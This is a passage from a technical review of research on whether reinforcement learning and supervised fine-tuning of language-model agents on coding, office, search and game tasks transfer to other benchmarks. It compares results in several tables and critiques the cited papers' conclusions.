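A more recent study found much larger gains from coding practice, but only on other coding and terminal tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a harness it had not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems that take hours, it went from one success in 20 to five in 20.

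These results bear on whether an outcome reward can teach an agent to check its work, though they can't serve as a control for search. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed, and it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts by the original and trained models on the same tasks. In one task, both had to write a decompressor without a reference program to test it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so it could test whether its decompressor recovered the compressed data. In another, the original model wrongly treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, then tested its solution with data built on the same mistake. The trained model worked out a case with a known answer and used it as an independent test.

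Earlier evidence showed that outcome rewards did not make search agents more careful. Coding agents may differ because they can run their programs and find mistakes in time to fix them, so checking often changes the reward. A search agent can only look for another passage, and if its first guess was right, it earns the full reward without looking.

The examples probably overstate the change, however. Mehta and colleagues mostly looked at tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had passed, and the trained model was bound to look more careful on those. They don't report how often either model checked its work across all tasks.

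*Hybrid-Gym* (2026), citing work published at about the same time, reports that agents trained only to fix reported bugs don't reliably improve at writing tests or building libraries. Mehta and colleagues' training set was broader, covering both changes to existing software and command-line tasks.

### A code interpreter trained on mathematics

In a narrower study, *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then tested them with the same tool on other subjects. Besides GPQA, they used TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, and WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to philosophy. Scores are in percent.

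| Model | Tool | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | No | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B, untrained | Yes | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 7B, trained on mathematics | Yes | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| 32B, untrained | No | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| 32B, untrained | Yes | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| 32B, trained on mathematics | Yes | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

The gains are clear, but their size depends on the baseline. On WebInstruct, the trained 7B model scored 21.3 points higher than the untrained model with the tool and 13.2 points higher than the untrained model without it. The tool made the untrained models worse on all three tests. On a set of math problems, it lowered the untrained 7B model's score from 51.9% to 18.0%, which suggests that the model was struggling with the format rather than the questions.

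Training certainly taught the format. For a model that began without instruction tuning, the share of correctly formatted output rose from about 0.3 to 1.0. When Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the reward for correct format, the trained 7B model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct instead of 73.6%. Much of what carried over from mathematics to biology or business was therefore probably the ability to use this interpreter. The experiment is closer to giving a search agent new questions with the same search engine than to giving it office work.

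### From office work to coding

The clearest transfer between different kinds of work comes from training on office tasks rather than search questions. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Each task required many steps and several MCP tools. Before and after training, they tested the model on five outside benchmarks, including Toolathlon, which consists of long tasks across many applications.

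| Benchmark | Kind of work | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | +9.6 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Tool calling | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command line | +2.8 |

The training set contained no software engineering tasks, yet the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to four habits that became more common in both office and coding tasks: choosing sensible goals, gathering the information a task requires, keeping sight of the main goal during smaller repairs, and checking that the work is complete. The model had imitated a teacher before reinforcement learning began, so it may have copied some of these habits instead of discovering them through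 rewards. Surge AI, the company behind both papers and the October coding study, supplies training data and has a commercial interest in finding that small sets of expert-written tasks transfer widely.

If the result holds up, an agent can get better at long jobs in general without practicing on search questions. The gains that *Iris* reports on τ-bench and BFCL could then come from long tool use of any kind. To show that search practice has special value, the developers of *Iris* would have to train separate copies of one model on equal amounts of search, office work or coding, then test them all on the same tasks outside that training. Xi and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind with games, shopping and household tasks, and the best kind of practice depended on the test.

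## Training choices that widen or narrow transfer

Developers can't train an agent on every task it will meet, so it would help to know which kinds of training most improve performance on other tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* is the most direct attempt to find out. Liu and colleagues started every run from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, which had already been through a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained it by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in three others, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the last four checkpoints of each 150-step run.

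| Trained in | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.3 | 21.9 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 35.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | – |
| Sokoban | 34.0 | 20.0 | – | 13.0 |
| WebShop | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 30.5 | – | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All twelve held-out scores fell, so the comparison is about which training lowers them least. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, mostly found gains in similar environments. They used Qwen instead of Llama, which may explain some of the difference. The Llama model had also already been trained on trajectories from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, so its scores had more room to fall.

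### Long observations and long plans

Liu and colleagues link the size of the losses to two properties of the training environment. They measured both by having the starting model make 128 attempts in each environment. State information richness is the average number of characters describing the situation at each step. Planning complexity is the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

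| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on Sokoban and SciWorld, the two environments with the longest attempts, hurt performance elsewhere the least. Sokoban also has the most text per state, while SciWorld has a medium amount. SciWorld's tasks closely resemble ALFWorld's, yet the SciWorld score fell to 10.0 after training on ALFWorld and only to 13.0 after training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle. One explanation is that Sokoban makes the agent pick out the relevant facts from a long list of coordinates and plan several moves ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, while ALFWorld's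 short descriptions let the agent succeed with habits that work only in ALFWorld.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. WebShop has the shortest attempts, but training on it left the SciWorld score slightly higher than training on Sokoban did. The agents also learned different amounts in their training environments. When Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps, the gain in Sokoban rose to 68 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld from training there. The SciWorld score then dropped to 9.7, which erased Sokoban training's advantage over ALFWorld training on SciWorld. Averaged across all three held-out environments, the loss from Sokoban training was still smaller than the loss from ALFWorld training (4.7 points against 6.7).

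The two measures are also rough. In the printed example, the contents of a Sokoban grid take up only about 400 characters, so most of the 3,114 are probably rules and instructions repeated at every step. The step count mostly reflects how often the model fails. If its success rates in these samples matched those in the first table, a solved Sokoban puzzle took about 7 steps and a solved ALFWorld task about 13, the opposite of what the averages suggest. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

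### Irrelevant details

They therefore tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees. In ALFWorld the agent might read about a greasy mug near the sink, in WebShop about a sale on pajamas, and in Sokoban about a leaking pipe outside the room. Half of the training attempts included such details. The experiment started from two models, the one with SFT and one that had only had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop.

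Of 15 held-out scores, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The largest gain was in WebShop after Sokoban training, from 15.0 to 24.8. The method reduced the damage to held-out scores while hardly changing scores in the training environments on average, but it rarely turned a loss into a gain.

Liu and colleagues take the result as causal support for richness. But random additions make observations more varied as well as longer, and the variety may explain the benefit. If length were the cause, ALFWorld should have benefited most, because its states are by far the shortest. It benefited least, by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.7 for WebShop, whose pages were already long. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph at every step would separate the two explanations. MiniMax's experience with M2, described earlier, also suggests that variety helps.

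### Explicit reasoning and earlier SFT

In all these runs the model writes out its reasoning before each action. Without this step, 13 of the 17 held-out scores in the paper were lower. After ALFWorld training, for example, the WebShop score was 1.0 without the reasoning and 30.5 with it. Scores in the training environment sometimes improved without the reasoning. In Sokoban, for instance, the gain rose from 35.7 to 60.7 points. Apparently an agent can learn to do well in one environment in ways that are useless in another.

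However, Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off during both training and testing, and they don't report how the starting model scores without it. Some of the drop may come from testing without reasoning.

Their comparison of the two starting models shows the effect of earlier SFT, which covered SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop but not Sokoban. The last two columns show how many points the model lost or gained in later reinforcement learning.

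| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | Did the SFT cover the test? | Change without SFT | Change with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +0.3 | −5.1 |

SFT protected the environments it covered but left the other one more vulnerable to harm. The protection took little data, as WebShop supplied only about 4% of the SFT examples, and these were a model's own attempts, unfiltered for success. The evidence of harm is weaker because it comes from one environment, where the model rarely succeeded anyway.

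### What this would predict for search training

None of the four environments involves answering questions with a search engine, so applying these results to search agents is inference. A search agent's observations are rich and varied because it reads several new passages after each query, but an agent trained like Search-R1 usually stops after two or three searches. In both respects it most resembles WebShop, which ranked third of the four.

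If the account is right, training on questions that take dozens of searches should transfer better than training on ordinary multi-hop questions. Irrelevant passages in the search results should also help, as long as they don't make the questions impossible to answer. Including a small share of household or office trajectories in the SFT data should protect those skills during later search training, but skills missing from the data should get somewhat worse. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions in a controlled experiment on a search agent, although a comparison by Databricks, discussed below, is relevant to the one about longer searches.

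### Training in several environments

A more obvious remedy is to train in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues took the 7B agents they had trained in one environment and trained them again in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The table shows how much of the first skill the agents kept.

| First environment | Score before the second stage | Average score after it | Worst change |
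|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | 85.9 | −1.4, after SearchQA |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 45.2 | −3.2, after ALFWorld |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 75.0 | −9.3, after SearchQA |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 88.8 | −6.4, after BabyAI |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 89.5 | −0.2, after TextCraft |

The average loss was 2.0 points, which is small compared with the gains from the first stage. Search training lowered an untrained model's ALFWorld score by almost ten points, but an agent already trained on ALFWorld fell only from 92.0 to 90.6. Together with the SFT results above, this suggests that a skill is at risk when it is only half learned and that thorough practice protects it. For example, the Llama model with only 20 steps of WebShop training lost more than half its WebShop score.

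After the second stage, agents scored 2.3 points lower on average than agents trained in the second environment alone, and they scored higher in only five of the 20 orders. When search came second, the shortfall was 4.1 points. These results are slightly worse than Xi and colleagues imply when they say that the second stage matches or exceeds training in that environment alone.

The order also affected environments that the agent never trained in:

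| Training | TextCraft | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.63 | 26.56 | 28.59 |
| BabyAI, then SearchQA | 40.63 | 24.06 | 33.71 |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | 25.00 | 14.06 | 44.36 |

Training on BabyAI before SearchQA beat the reverse order by 15.63 points in TextCraft and 10.00 in ALFWorld, but trailed it by 10.65 in WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute the gains to a progression from easy to hard, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little. That doesn't explain the WebShop result. Within search, an easy-to-hard order didn't help. The 7B model scored 44.8 after easy questions followed by hard ones, 46.1 after a mixture and 46.9 after hard questions alone. The order matters, but with one run per order, it's hard to say which one a developer should choose.

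They also compared training in all five environments in turn with training on a random mixture of all their tasks. They report similar final scores, though ALFWorld and SearchQA showed more forgetting over the longer sequences. The mixture seems the simpler choice, because it keeps training on every environment throughout. But the comparison trained on all five environments, so it can't show whether a mixture helps with a sixth. DeepSeek's general tasks are better evidence that wide variety in training helps with unfamiliar tools.

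### Several kinds of document search

Databricks' *KARL* (2026) examines the same question within search. The company, which sells such systems to businesses, trained GLM-4.5-Air on two very different tasks. BrowseComp-Plus requires finding one hidden fact, while TREC-Biogen requires writing a short report that combines findings from many biomedical abstracts. Each agent had a single search tool. The four held-out tasks were calculating from financial reports (FinanceBench), solving technical problems (FreshStack), listing every person or thing that meets a condition (QAMPARI) and answering questions about the company's meeting notes (PMBench). Scores reflect the share of required facts that the answers contain.

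| Trained on | BrowseComp-Plus | TREC-Biogen | FinanceBench | FreshStack | QAMPARI | PMBench | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.7 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 52.9 | 45.9 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 59.6 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 51.3 |
| TREC-Biogen | 42.2 | 85.0 | 68.3 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 53.3 |
| Both | 58.5 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 35.7 | 53.7 |

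Training on TREC-Biogen and a second search task beat training on TREC-Biogen alone by only 0.4 points on average. That doesn't support Databricks's conclusion that training on varied kinds of search generalizes "substantially better" than training on one, although the TREC-Biogen agent had three rounds of training and the combined agent had two. Harness-1 also improved on many kinds of document search after reinforcement learning on financial filings alone, although its supervised fine-tuning data was broader.

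The individual scores are better evidence for training on varied tasks. Training on both tasks raised all four held-out scores by 1.9 to 3.3 points, while training on either one alone raised some and lowered others. Single-task training helped on held-out tasks that require a similar number of facts per question. BrowseComp-Plus and FinanceBench require one, and the other tasks require several. The agent trained on BrowseComp-Plus improved on FinanceBench and got slightly worse on the other three held-out tasks, while the agent trained on TREC-Biogen improved on those three and got slightly worse on FinanceBench. Agents seem to learn when an answer is complete, as the earlier comparison of short answers and reports also suggested. Some test sets are small (PMBench has 57 questions), so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent across the held-out tasks.

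These results count against the prediction that training on longer searches transfers better. Training on BrowseComp-Plus hardly changed the held-out average, even though a typical attempt in the first round took 50 steps, compared with four for TREC-Biogen.

One possible reason is that much of what the BrowseComp-Plus agent learned was how to summarize. When its history grows too long, the harness has the model compress it, and training rewards these summaries along with the searches. Databricks tested the two skills separately by letting one model search and another write the summaries:

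| Model that searches | Summaries by the untrained model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44 | 54 |
| Trained | 46 | 57 |

Better summaries alone added ten points, compared with two for better searching alone. Skill at summarizing long histories would help little with tasks that finish before the history fills up. It might help more with long coding or office jobs, which the study didn't include.

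Databricks also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GLM-4.5-Air learned to imitate two experts, each trained on a separate task. When each agent combined 15 parallel attempts per question, the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 78.4 on the training tasks and 62.7 on the held-out ones, compared with 75.3 and 59.6 for the SFT agent. The company says that reinforcement learning develops more general search skills, but its advantage over SFT was no larger on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks (3.1 points on both).

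### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

SFT is thought to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the earlier results on renamed tools and failed calls partly support this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which an agent first picks an approach to a problem and then carries it out. In this model, reinforcement learning rewards every approach that works when the agent tries it, and keeps the agent's original preferences among those approaches. SFT strengthens only the approaches used in the demonstrations.

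Suppose a model has three approaches to a new task (the numbers are invented). Approaches A and B both work on all the training questions and C works on none. The demonstrations for SFT use only A. If training runs to its theoretical limit, and the new task is similar enough for the preferences to carry over, the model picks each approach this often:

| Approach | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
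|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

In the limit, reinforcement learning removes C and scales up the rest, so A's share rises to 50 ÷ (50 + 30) = 62.5% and B's to 37.5%. If the new task can only be solved with B, reinforcement learning has helped, while SFT has left the model unable to solve it. If the task requires C, neither method leaves the model able to solve it. Reinforcement learning therefore fails when the new task depends on an approach that the training tasks never rewarded. Real training stops well short of the limit, so approaches become rarer but don't disappear.

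The paper's experiments loosely fit this picture. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question instead of 3.24. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model made a Gemma model worse at everything tested outside mathematics, but it improved the smaller Qwen model, whose habits were presumably closer to the larger model's, on some tasks.

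Other researchers think the cause is the data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that most of the difference comes from training on the model's own attempts, not from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Slightly outdated attempts may be good enough, which would suit recipes like KARL's that collect a large batch before each round of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that training on the model's own attempts changes its output less, and that the size of this change predicts forgetting. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more even though its output had changed more, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

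The best comparison for agents is NVIDIA's *PivotRL* (2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on four kinds of agent work, using the same expert trajectories for both methods. The reinforcement learning method stops a recorded trajectory partway, lets the model propose several next actions, and rewards any that would work, even if the expert did something else. The table shows changes in score, in percentage points, including on two benchmarks that need no tools, AIME25 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

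| Trained on | Gain on that work, SFT | Gain on that work, PivotRL | AIME25, SFT | AIME25, PivotRL | LiveCodeBench, SFT | LiveCodeBench, PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | +14.1 | +19.5 | −9.8 | −0.4 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Software repair | +18.3 | +13.6 | −3.8 | −1.0 | −9.3 | +0.4 |
| Command line | +8.3 | +14.6 | −64.5 | −3.1 | −21.4 | −2.0 |
| Web search | −1.0 | +8.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 | +0.4 |

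Over eight such tests and all four kinds of training, SFT lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points, while PivotRL raised them by 0.2. Much of the SFT drop comes from the command-line run, where scores fell sharply. SFT on web search did almost no harm to other skills, but it didn't improve search either, as the model's BrowseComp score went from 2.5% to 1.5%. PivotRL raised that score to 11.3% and left mathematics and programming almost unchanged, so it may suit people who want to add search to a general model.

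These tests only measure whether a model can still reason and recall facts. Reinforcement learning caused much larger losses in other multi-step environments, such as ten points in ALFWorld after search training and 19 points in WebShop in Liu and colleagues' experiments. An agent may keep its mathematical ability while getting worse at household or shopping tasks. It can also lose search abilities it had earlier in training. In Bian and colleagues' search-training run, the gap between what earlier checkpoints had solved and what the latest one could solve widened as training went on.
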